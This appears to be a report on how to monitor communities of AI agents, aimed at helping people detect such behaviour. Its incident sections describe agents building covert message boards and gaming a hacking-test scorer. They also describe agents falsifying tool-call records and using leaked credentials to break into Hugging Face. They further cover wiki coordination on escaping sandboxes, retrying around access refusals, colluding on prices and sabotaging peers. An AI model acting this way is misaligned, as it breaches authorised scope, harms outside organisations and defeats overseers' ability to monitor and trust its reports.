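# Monitoring the Behaviour of AI Agent Communities

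## What is an AI agent community, and what does monitoring one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools, memory or messages, whereas a chatbot only answers the prompt it is given. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through whatever software it can access, observes the outcome and starts again. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text.

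An AI agent community is a set of agents that can read or affect one another's output through a shared space, whether or not anyone intended them to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for dedicated platforms on which agents are the main participants. The wider definition also covers workplaces and communities that form by accident, as the following cases show.

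Moltbook is a public forum, laid out like Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote while humans officially only watch. It opened in January 2026 and Meta bought it in March. According to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the platform reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, but listed only 214,000 of them as verified and linked to a human.

A team of agents that shares code is a more ordinary kind of community. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all shared a forum and a code repository, so agents could build on each other's code.

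The third case is a message board that agents improvised. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found that they could leave messages in the cache of an internal store for software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) established that about 1,200 agents used the cache this way. Roughly 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI had cleared away an earlier board without detecting it. Monitoring therefore includes finding out that a community exists, as well as watching what its members do and say.

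Descriptions of such behaviour use words that normally apply to people, such as "plan" and "collude". Reid and colleagues use these words for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent, and the words are best read the same way in other work on the subject.

### Four kinds of flagged agent

A monitor may be a person, a statistical program or another language model. It raises a flag when an agent stands out, and the agent behind the flag may be any of these:

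- A **misaligned** agent pursues aims its operator does not want, without an outsider having made it do so.
- A **compromised** agent is one that an outsider has turned against its operator, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads.
- A **malfunctioning** agent pursues the aim its operator gave it and fails, because it misreads a result, say, or repeats a step endlessly.
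- A merely **unusual** agent does what its operator wants, by a rare route or on a rare task.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent is compromised, the operator has to find the outsider and close the security hole they used. A malfunctioning agent needs to be repaired, and an unusual one should be left to keep working. Misalignment is the hardest case to deal with because other agents built on the same model may have the same fault.

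Outward behaviour often does not show which kind it is. Suppose a log shows that one agent has locked another agent's account. The first agent may be removing a competitor in pursuit of its own aim, or obeying an instruction that an intruder planted. It may have confused two account names. Or its operator may have put it in charge of security and wanted the account locked. The log entry would be the same in all four cases, because it records only the act and not the aim, instruction or error behind it.

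Something close to this happened in an experiment where Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents quickly took one another for saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. Someone who saw only the account locks could easily have suspected an intruder, but reading the three sets of instructions would have shown them where the trouble began. Even then, the label is debatable, because the experimenters gave the contradictory orders but nobody ordered malware.

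Heavy traffic is similarly ambiguous. Campbell and Knight warn on the blog of the company Scale AI that a benign agent among many other agents can drift into behaviour that looks like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a service with requests until it fails. They give no measurements, but something similar happened in another of Anthropic's experiments. Agents that were only trying to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity began querying it 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

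It is also hard to tell whether an agent's false statement is deceitful. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in realistic deployments in February 2026, agents reported a task as complete while the state of the underlying system contradicted them. Checking the system shows that such a report is false, but not that the agent meant to deceive, since an agent that misread the outcome would have written the same thing.

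On an open forum, the human operating an account can choose the subject of its posts and dictate the text. Exame found three Moltbook accounts that posted about every three minutes with great regularity. That regularity is a strong sign of automation, but it does not show who chose the subject or wrote the text. An agent that posts threats because its operator asked for them is not misaligned under the definition above.

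### Levels of observation

An observer can look at a single message, one agent over time, a pair of agents, or the whole group, and each level needs different data.

A monitor needs the text of a message to judge it, whether the message is public or private. Monitoring at this level takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to evade. Anderson cites a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Anthropic's model Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then passed these to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the subtasks were harmful only in combination.

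To judge an agent, a monitor needs a transcript, the record of that agent's run. A transcript contains the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), their results and, if someone has kept it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. In the example of the locked account, a transcript could help distinguish between several of the explanations. A planted instruction should appear in the text the agent read shortly before the lock, and a confused account name may show up in the reasoning. Some detectors read the model's activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes text.

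At the level of the pair, researchers study what passed from one agent to another. They often draw these contacts as an interaction graph, a network whose points are agents and whose lines are messages or other contacts between them. In the graph Li and colleagues built for Moltbook, a comment on a post draws a line from the commenter to the post's author, and a reply to a comment draws a line from the replier to the commenter. Such a graph leaves out silent readers. If an agent picks up a technique from a post and never replies, no line appears, even though someone tracing the technique would want to see that contact. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to the agents that read them as well as those that wrote them, because they had transcripts in addition to the board itself.

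The group needs monitoring in its own right because, as Anderson argues, many safety properties do not carry over from members to the whole. Agents that are each easy to monitor may be hard to monitor as a group, and the group may have dangerous capabilities that no member has. Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also describe failures that cannot be reduced to individual agents. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, for example, between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. After the experimenters removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. There were no messages to intercept, and a single price would have revealed very little, so an observer would have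 needed all the sellers' prices over time to see the pattern.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence of coordination. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for a new branch of the code. Anthropic attributes such coincidences to the agents running on the same model and facing the same situation. In a community of near-identical agents, a monitor that treated every coincidence as coordination would often be wrong.

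### Who holds the data

Anyone can collect public posts. Li and colleagues used a public dataset of 122,438 Moltbook posts, along with comments, reply threads and agent profiles, gathered through the platform's API. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Such datasets don't include the instructions behind a post or the agent's actions around it. Moltbook itself may not have these either. Exame explains that the language model can run on the operator's own computer or server, and the platform receives the finished message.

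Different parties hold the other kinds of data. Whoever runs a private channel holds its messages. The operator usually holds the tool calls and their results. Written reasoning may be held by the operator or by the company that supplies the model, which may choose not to release it. Only someone who runs the model itself can get its activations, either by recording them as the model runs or by feeding the same text through the same model again.

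Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the governance their agents share, which is a fair guide to who can see what. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can in principle collect everything. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, so each sees its own agents in full and the others only as far as the agreement provides. In open environments such as Moltbook, no central authority governs the agents, and an observer may have millions of posts but no transcripts.

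OpenAI's improvised board falls under singular governance, so the record is rich. The company gave Wijk and colleagues some 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators still depended on the company for access. They worked on its premises for six days and could request datasets, but could not query its infrastructure directly. Having the data also does not guarantee that they are complete or true. Some communication had gone through outside services, most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained tool calls the agents had falsified.

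### Three sources of evidence

Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a baseline, which is a record of ordinary behaviour. It does not need examples of every kind of misconduct in advance, but it can find only departures from the baseline. It may therefore flag an agent that is merely unusual and miss misconduct that has become common in the community. It can work at any level, from the wording of a message to the shape of the interaction graph.

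A second approach is to trace knowledge transfer, in which one agent acquires a fact, technique or disposition from another agent's output. If several agents begin to use the same method of evading a test, tracing can help show whether one invented it and the rest copied it, or each invented it independently. The distinction affects the remedy, because deleting a message stops copying but doesn't prevent independent invention. Tracing requires data about pairs of agents and knowledge of which agents read which outputs.

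Peer reports are complaints or warnings by one agent about another agent's conduct. Agents may see things that no outside monitor sees, such as private messages or damage to a shared file, but they may be wrong about what they see. If one of the agents in Anthropic's translation experiment had filed a report, it would probably have been accurate about the locked accounts but wrong about the motive, because each agent mistook conflicting instructions for deliberate sabotage. A malfunctioning or compromised agent can also file reports.

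### Measuring a detector

Whatever the source of evidence, the quality of a detector comes down to how it sorts guilty agents from innocent ones. Take an invented community of 100 agents, 10 of which misbehave:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misbehaving agents | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent agents | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The **detection rate** is the share of misbehaving agents that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The **false alarm rate** is the share of innocent agents that it flags, 9 of 90, or 10 per cent. **Precision** is the share of flagged agents that misbehaved, 8 of 17, or about 47 per cent. The **base rate** is the share of all agents that misbehave, 10 per cent.

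The false alarm rate differs from the chance that a given flag is false, though the two are easily confused. In this community, the detector flags only 10 per cent of innocent agents, yet more than half of its flags are false because innocent agents outnumber misbehaving ones nine to one. Precision falls further when misbehaviour is rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

Most detectors give each agent a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an agent is flagged. A lower threshold flags more misbehaving agents but also more innocent ones. The usual summary measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen misbehaving agent higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An operator cannot tell from AUROC how many false alarms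 to expect at the threshold in use, because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

All these figures depend on which agents the tester counted as misbehaving. A test that uses planted compromised agents measures how well a detector finds compromised agents. Misaligned agents may behave quite differently, so the score alone is no reason to expect the detector to find them equally well.

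## Which signals did misbehaving agents leave in the incidents of 2026?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left an unusually full record, so Wijk and colleagues could compare an agent's posts with its actions and reasoning. Most of what is known about the year's other incidents comes from public posts or short company disclosures, which support fewer conclusions.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a string of data that proves a break-in succeeded. The instructions ruled out any other method. However, the test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95 per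 cent of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

No outsider had turned these agents against OpenAI, so they were misaligned rather than compromised. The distinction is slightly unclear, because the agents gave each other assignments and may have treated the assignments as instructions. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained its models to work under a coordinating agent.

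### A package store becomes a message board

The agents installed software from Artifactory, an internal package store, and came to use its cache to exchange messages. They all used the same copy of the store, so an agent could see traces of what others had fetched even before any of them tried to communicate. Agents were already leaving each other messages in the cache on 26 June, the day one of them gained administrator access to the store. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused several evaluations. On 6 July it switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages.

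The outage is the only signal in this incident known to have made OpenAI act before the attack. OpenAI dealt with the weakness that had given agents administrator access, but agents could still leave messages in the store. The first of the new runs began at about 21:00 on 7 July (all times are UTC), and by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating again.

The main board began at 23:00 that evening, when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help. It had decided that its task was impossible and had noticed other agents using the store. Other agents soon found the message and worked out how to reply. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!"

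An administrator who opened the store would have found little that looked like ordinary use. When OpenAI copied the contents on 20 July, the relevant part of the cache held about 20 million entries. Some 1.2 million began with the same two letters, a convention that kept the agents' messages at the top of the listing. Most of the others were by-products of cheating on hacking tests, and after a first look at a sample, Wijk and colleagues thought that fewer than 5 per cent looked legitimate. The agents had been active for 12 days when OpenAI made the copy, so the store probably looked more ordinary on the first evening.

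Questions addressed to named agents in a list of software packages are one of the clearer signals, because they don't belong there and anyone with access to the package store can read them. A few strange entries would be much weaker evidence, since a test or a faulty program can also leave them.

Agents built on other companies' models have improvised channels too. Anderson describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. An account that appears in two supposedly separate runs is a more specific signal than odd text, and an observer can find it just by comparing the account names in the two records.

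### Bursts of traffic

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The total eventually passed 70,000 messages and files, and the hourly rate peaked on 11 July, the day of the main attack.

How well a simple counter would have detected this activity depends on what it counted. The agents could post only short entries, so they split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and these pieces make up about 87 per cent of the 1.2 million entries. A monitor that counted entries would therefore mostly have measured file transfers, and one agent sending a large archive could have added more entries than a long conversation among fifty agents. Counting the different agents that wrote to the store would have shown the community's growth more directly.

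Some of the rise also came from OpenAI launching further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, many of which joined the board. Traffic can climb for innocent reasons even without new arrivals, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with the overloaded job queue. A burst is a good reason to look at what the requests contain, but it is weak evidence of why the agents are making them.

The content of the agents' messages changed over the first two days. On the first evening, the agents sent many questions and requests for help, and much of their activity was aimed at finding valid solutions, although they were not supposed to be working together. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

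The agents made this shift because of a mistaken belief. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they put enormous effort into defeating the check they expected.

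### An agent that gave the orders

About ten hours after the board started, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the new agent took over as organiser. It divided the work of deceiving the scorer into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Many of these agents then delegated parts of their work to others.

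Wijk and colleagues estimate that this one agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20 per cent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July. These estimates are uncertain because they come from comparing two ways of classifying messages. With hundreds of agents on the board, an equal share would have been well under 1 per cent. The agent also influenced agents it had not addressed directly. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that could be traced back to it.

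This pattern would be normal in a team that an operator has set up, since many such teams have a coordinating agent that may send nearly all the assignments. It is suspicious only where nobody appointed a coordinator, and here the agents were not supposed to be in contact at all.

It would also have pointed to the wrong agent for some purposes. Agents including JAN183411 and LILY led the attack on Hugging Face. The busiest organiser of the cheating projects had a smaller role. It sent some assignments once the attack was under way, and seemed to lose interest when these turned up nothing useful. A monitor that removed the most prominent agent on 9 July would have left both JAN183411 and LILY in place.

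Names were a further difficulty, because agents chose their own and any agent could post under any name. The transcripts later confirmed that a name usually belonged to one agent, but on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Programs that distribute software routinely use signatures, but agents that are meant to be isolated have no need to prove their identity to each other.

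### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own run, so that the others could learn from the result. This made little sense if all they wanted was to pass their own test. For example, a volunteer might disable the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the volunteer had almost no chance of completing its task.

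The organiser appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them to take part. One message approved an experiment on condition that the volunteer would "accept permadeath". One agent still had a very large budget and was reluctant to waste it. After others urged it on, it decided that its prospects were already poor and wrote "Sacrifice rational".

Many volunteers had already seen the calculated flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it, so they may have believed they were giving up much less than an outsider would assume. Wijk and colleagues give many examples of such experiments but don't report what share of agents took part.

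Without the reasoning, an observer would see only that a run had ended early. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Immediately after, an agent warned the rest to abandon an experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. The timing is consistent with the experiment having stopped them, but the investigators did not confirm this.

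A much larger group, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably shut these agents down. An operator who knew only when each run ended could not have told a group of volunteers from a technical fault.

### The turn towards Hugging Face

The interest in Hugging Face grew out of the work on the scorer. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there containing records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone on the board had login details. At about 09:40 the next day, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet and posted them for everyone to use.

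For the rest of 10 July, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. Hugging Face's systems rejected some of them as bots, and several agents began looking for ways around the block. At about 04:40 on 11 July, agent 38148c extracted data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent did the same and posted instructions.

The community then changed direction within hours. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent, though some may have helped only briefly. By 16:00, when JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server, most messages on the board were about the attack. Coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes" of work, and by early on 12 July the agents had reached private databases and code. On 13 July, Hugging Face shut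 out the agents that remained.

Anyone reading the board would have seen two warnings. The first was the appearance of another company's credentials, about 19 hours before the first theft of data. A monitor could have detected these from a single message without knowing the community's usual behaviour, though a search for such credentials would also pick up harmless test accounts. The second warning was the change of subject. Participation began to climb steeply at about 06:00, some ten hours before JAN183411's breakthrough. To notice this change, a monitor would have needed messages from many agents and some record of their earlier discussions.

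About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part in the discussions. They were probably more inclined to misbehave than the rest because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The figure of 90 per cent therefore does not mean that nine in ten agents of this kind will join an attack when others do.

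It is also unclear how much the agents were following one another. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or for other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned a wish to help their peers. The researchers did not check the sorting closely, but if it is roughly right, most of these agents joined because they shared a problem and had just heard of a promising way to solve it. An observer who looked only for agents giving each other orders would have missed much of the movement.

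### Altered records and frank reasoning

Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, at least 20 per cent expressed a clear interest in altering them. Estimates were around 50 per cent under looser criteria that also covered other kinds of tampering with the scorer. Far fewer succeeded. The investigators found falsified tool calls in 96 transcripts. These calls were all small tests that were easy to spot once someone was looking, and the investigators could not rule out subtler cases.

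In the investigators' report, 20 per cent of agents showed an interest in tampering with their records, whether or not they tried it, and the purpose in the cases the investigators saw was to fool the automated scorer. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and in weak terms about avoiding detection by humans. Press accounts have made this sound more like a cover-up. Chetan Arora, who works on cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five agents had tried to tamper with their records to hide what they had done. His practical point still holds, because a monitor that reads a falsified record will be misled whoever the falsification was meant for.

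The investigators discovered the falsified calls only on their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. They had delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An innocent agent may also have reason to edit logs, for instance if its task is to repair the software that produces them.

The agents seem to have made no effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could also have read it. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. This reasoning is the most revealing part of the record. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often stated that what they or others were doing was not part of the task, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another acknowledged that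 the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Statements like these help distinguish misalignment from malfunction. An agent that describes the limit correctly and then crosses it has not simply mistaken Hugging Face for part of its assigned target. But a monitor would also have to check what the agent did next, because a well-behaved agent may mention a limit in order to respect it. In this incident, one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

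The transcripts suggest that a person who read the reasoning of almost any participant on 11 July would have found plenty to worry about, although the scale of the operation was visible only in the group. Arora, however, told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually and that the danger appeared only at the level of the group. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these evaluations, so the incident shows which signals existed but not whether OpenAI's usual monitors would have picked them up.

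### A dormant German wiki

An earlier message board was on DseWiki, a public German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Then agents that described themselves as OpenAI's left some 18,000 posts there.

tbreak gives the dates from the report by the researchers who uncovered the activity. Agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. The numbers rose sharply in June, when agents started to address one another. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, places the incident in mid-June, which fits that peak. Accounts of its length differ, from six weeks to roughly two months.

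The agents had a web-lookup task for which they were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways of getting round their restrictions. For OpenAI, the first successful edit was therefore a violation, and detecting it required no knowledge of the wiki's normal traffic. The site's owner had no such rule but did have a baseline of about two edits a year, and almost any comparison with it would have revealed the change. However, spam or former users returning could also have explained that change.

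Other details point more clearly to agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents gave themselves 3,700 distinct names, or about one name for every five posts. Thousands of people do not usually join a small hobby site and leave after a few posts each. About 98.5 per cent of the agents' edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. This supports the agents' account of where they came from but does not prove it, because many other companies also rent computers from Azure.

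OpenAI noticed while the agents were still posting. Clark quotes the researchers as saying that activity plummeted a day after the company found out, probably because it intervened. CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports their claim that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the agents began posting. Outsiders learned of the posts much later. The researchers told Reuters that they found them in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and their findings appeared in early September. OpenAI has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident".

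If OpenAI did intervene in June, it had already dealt with agents building a message board before the July evaluations began. The agents on the wiki and those in the package store were doing much the same thing with different software. A monitor that looked for any unauthorised writing by agents might have found both boards, while one designed to watch only the wiki would have missed the one in the package store.

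After the wiki posts were published, other people could search for similar posts elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases on other sites. He and other volunteers say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and much of the evidence has not yet been independently confirmed.

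Searching for known phrases is easy and needs only public text, but it misses agents that don't write like those already caught. It also cannot show who ran the agents, and the volunteers have not been able to connect most of the new sites to a company. Now that the phrases are public, people can also imitate them.

### The Medicare portal

Most of the signals so far came from groups, but in the Australian Medicare case the warning sign was a single agent's response to being refused access. An OpenAI agent was supposed to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. According to The Indian Express, when the Medicare website denied it access by one route, it tried another. It got into a part of the system that it had no permission to use.

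Arora argues that monitoring should have treated this sequence as a warning sign. It is easy to define, and a monitor could look for it in an agent's tool calls while the agent is still running. The same sequence occurred on 10 July, when Hugging Face rejected agents as bots and they began looking for a way past the block. The first theft of data followed hours later, early the next morning.

However, a competent agent should also try again when its first attempt fails. Links break, busy servers refuse requests, and the same table of statistics may be available on another public page. A monitor that flagged every repeat attempt would probably flag many innocent agents, though nobody has published figures from these incidents that show how many. The monitor would need to know whether the website's owner had meant to leave the second route open, and this is often not written down. Arora similarly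 says that monitoring can only be as good as the boundary it checks against.

The Australian government did not learn of the June access until September, according to CPO Magazine, which also reports a long and varied campaign by OpenAI agents against the statistics website of the UN's trade and development body. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. The company is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data to find out how far the activity went, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day. Checking the agents' activity while they were running would have involved far less data.

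### The signals compared

In the last column of the table, "in time" means before agents entered another organisation's systems or, for the wiki, while they were still posting.

| Signal | Data needed to see it | Innocent explanation | In time or only afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a package store | Contents of the store | Test entries or a faulty program | Visible in time, but OpenAI erased the first board without recognising it |
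| Burst of traffic | Request logs | A new batch of agents, or repeated attempts after an error | In time: the outage of 4 July led to an investigation |
| One agent issues a large share of assignments | Text and senders of messages | The operator appointed a coordinator | Visible from 9 July, but measured only afterwards |
| Agents sacrifice their own tasks | Times at which runs end, plus written reasoning | Crashes, spent budgets or a shutdown from outside | Early endings were visible in time; the motive emerged afterwards |
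| Another company's credentials appear in a message | Text of one message | Test accounts | Visible about 19 hours before the first theft of data, but recognised only afterwards |
| Many agents turn to the same target | Messages from the whole group over time | A shared assignment, or similar models having the same idea | Steep rise came after the first theft of data, but hours before the deepest access |
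| Interest in altering records | Written reasoning and tool calls | The agent's task is to repair logging software | Falsified calls came to light only afterwards |
| Reasoning admits that the activity is out of scope | Written reasoning and the actions that follow | The agent mentions a limit in order to respect it | Present in time, but monitoring was off |
| Sudden activity on a dormant website | Public edit history | Spam or returning users | In time for OpenAI; outsiders found it months later |
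| The same odd names and phrases on several sites | Public posts | Human imitation, or unconnected copies of one model | Only afterwards |
| A second route after a refusal | Tool calls and a record of permitted access | Ordinary troubleshooting | Visible in time, but the Australian government learned of it about three months later |

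## What does ordinary behaviour in an agent community look like?

Anomaly detection needs a baseline, because two hundred posts a day would have been an obvious sign of trouble on the dormant DseWiki but may be normal on a busy forum of automated accounts.

A monitor can compare an agent with its own past, with other agents at the same time, or with the role its operator gave it. Comparing an agent with its own past doesn't work for a newcomer, and it misses an agent that has misbehaved from the start. Comparing it with other agents misses misconduct that they share. Comparing it with its role requires someone to have written the role down. Whichever comparison the monitor uses, the baseline should come from similar agents doing similar work and contain little misconduct.

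Moltbook is the largest open record of agents talking to agents, so it is a natural place to look for a baseline. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges ten public datasets to follow agents through the forum's first month. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) maps who commented on whose posts in the first twelve days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 days of data from its own crawler and also tracks changes to the instructions that Moltbook gives its agents. The table compares their data with those of two studies mentioned earlier.

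| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 4 February | 122,438 | about 500,000 | 22,021 |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 20,040 | 192,410 | 15,083 |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1.04 million | 3.2 million | 148,335 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million | about 120,900 |
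| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January to 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million | 184,909 |

The post counts in these datasets are hard to reconcile. Price and colleagues covered four more days than Li and colleagues but collected only about a sixth as many posts. They warn that their crawler may have missed posts at busy times. Any figure for how often agents post, or how long they stay, therefore depends partly on which posts the crawler collected.

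### Very unequal activity

A Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where every account has the same amount, to almost 1, where one account has everything. Price and colleagues calculated 0.60 for posts, 0.93 for comments and 0.99 for upvotes. The top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of the upvotes. Contacts between agents were also uneven. In the interaction graph that Li and colleagues built, the median agent had 5 connections to other agents, the average was 19 and the maximum was 16,879.

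This undermines the common rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations above the average as an anomaly. The rule works well for quantities that cluster around a typical value, such as people's heights. On Moltbook, a few very large values dominate both the average and the standard deviation, and some account will always be hundreds of times busier than the typical one. One account wrote 2,480 comments and no posts in twelve days, which is extreme, but we can't tell from the count whether its operator wanted those comments.

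Bursts of activity are ordinary too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their study. About a quarter of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second, and 99 of the 100 agents acted in rapid bursts followed by long pauses. By this standard, the three accounts that Exame found posting every three minutes are unusually steady.

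An agent's own history would be a fairer comparison, but most agents on Moltbook have very little. Price and colleagues found that 46 per cent of accounts acted only once and fewer than 7 per cent acted more than 20 times. The median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. Missing posts probably make these periods of activity look shorter than they were, but Zerhoudi and colleagues also found rapid turnover in a much larger dataset. Of the agents with at least five actions, 93 per cent had stopped acting more than two days before the study ended.

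### Few conversations

Agents on Moltbook seldom answer each other. Researchers measure this as reciprocity, the share of contacts that run in both directions. Price and colleagues found about 1 per cent, Feng and colleagues 2.9 per cent, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.3 per cent, and Li and colleagues 12.9 per cent. These figures differ partly because Price and colleagues had only comments directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, whereas Li and colleagues included replies to other comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite figures between 22 and 60 per cent for human platforms.

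They also report that 91 per cent of authors never comment under their own posts, and that in 86 per cent of threads no comment receives a reply. But many of these threads are very short. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13 per cent had no replies to comments, and half reached at least three levels of replies.

Two agents that kept answering each other would therefore be unusual on Moltbook, and a monitor could reasonably take a closer look at them. In a team of agents writing code together, the same exchange would be routine. A monitor would also have to count contacts the same way over time. If it switched from the method of Price and colleagues to that of Li and colleagues, reciprocity could appear to rise thirteenfold without any change in behaviour.

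Prominence is a much weaker signal. Price and colleagues ranked agents by how much they commented on others and by how much attention their own posts attracted, and the two top-20 lists had no agents in common. A forum like this normally has some very busy commenters and some very popular authors. A central agent was more informative on OpenAI's improvised board, where nobody had appointed a coordinator.

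### Drift from a stated persona

Some agents on Moltbook have a persona, a short description of themselves on their public profile. Feng and colleagues tested whether agents keep to it. They used a small language model to turn each description, post and comment into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compared each agent's posts and comments with its description. To estimate what chance would produce, they also paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents. Five per cent of these random pairs had a similarity score above 0.698, compared with 5.8 per cent of posts and 11 per cent of comments paired with the agent's own description.

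So a post was hardly more likely to match its author's description closely than a stranger's. This may be partly because the descriptions are so alike. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 62 per cent of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, so a stranger's description will often fit about as well. Their own test gave a similar result, with 98 per cent of agents never posting in a community that matched the topic of their profile. But 63 per cent of all posts went to a single general community, which the platform's instructions used in every example, so posting there is weak evidence of an agent's interests.

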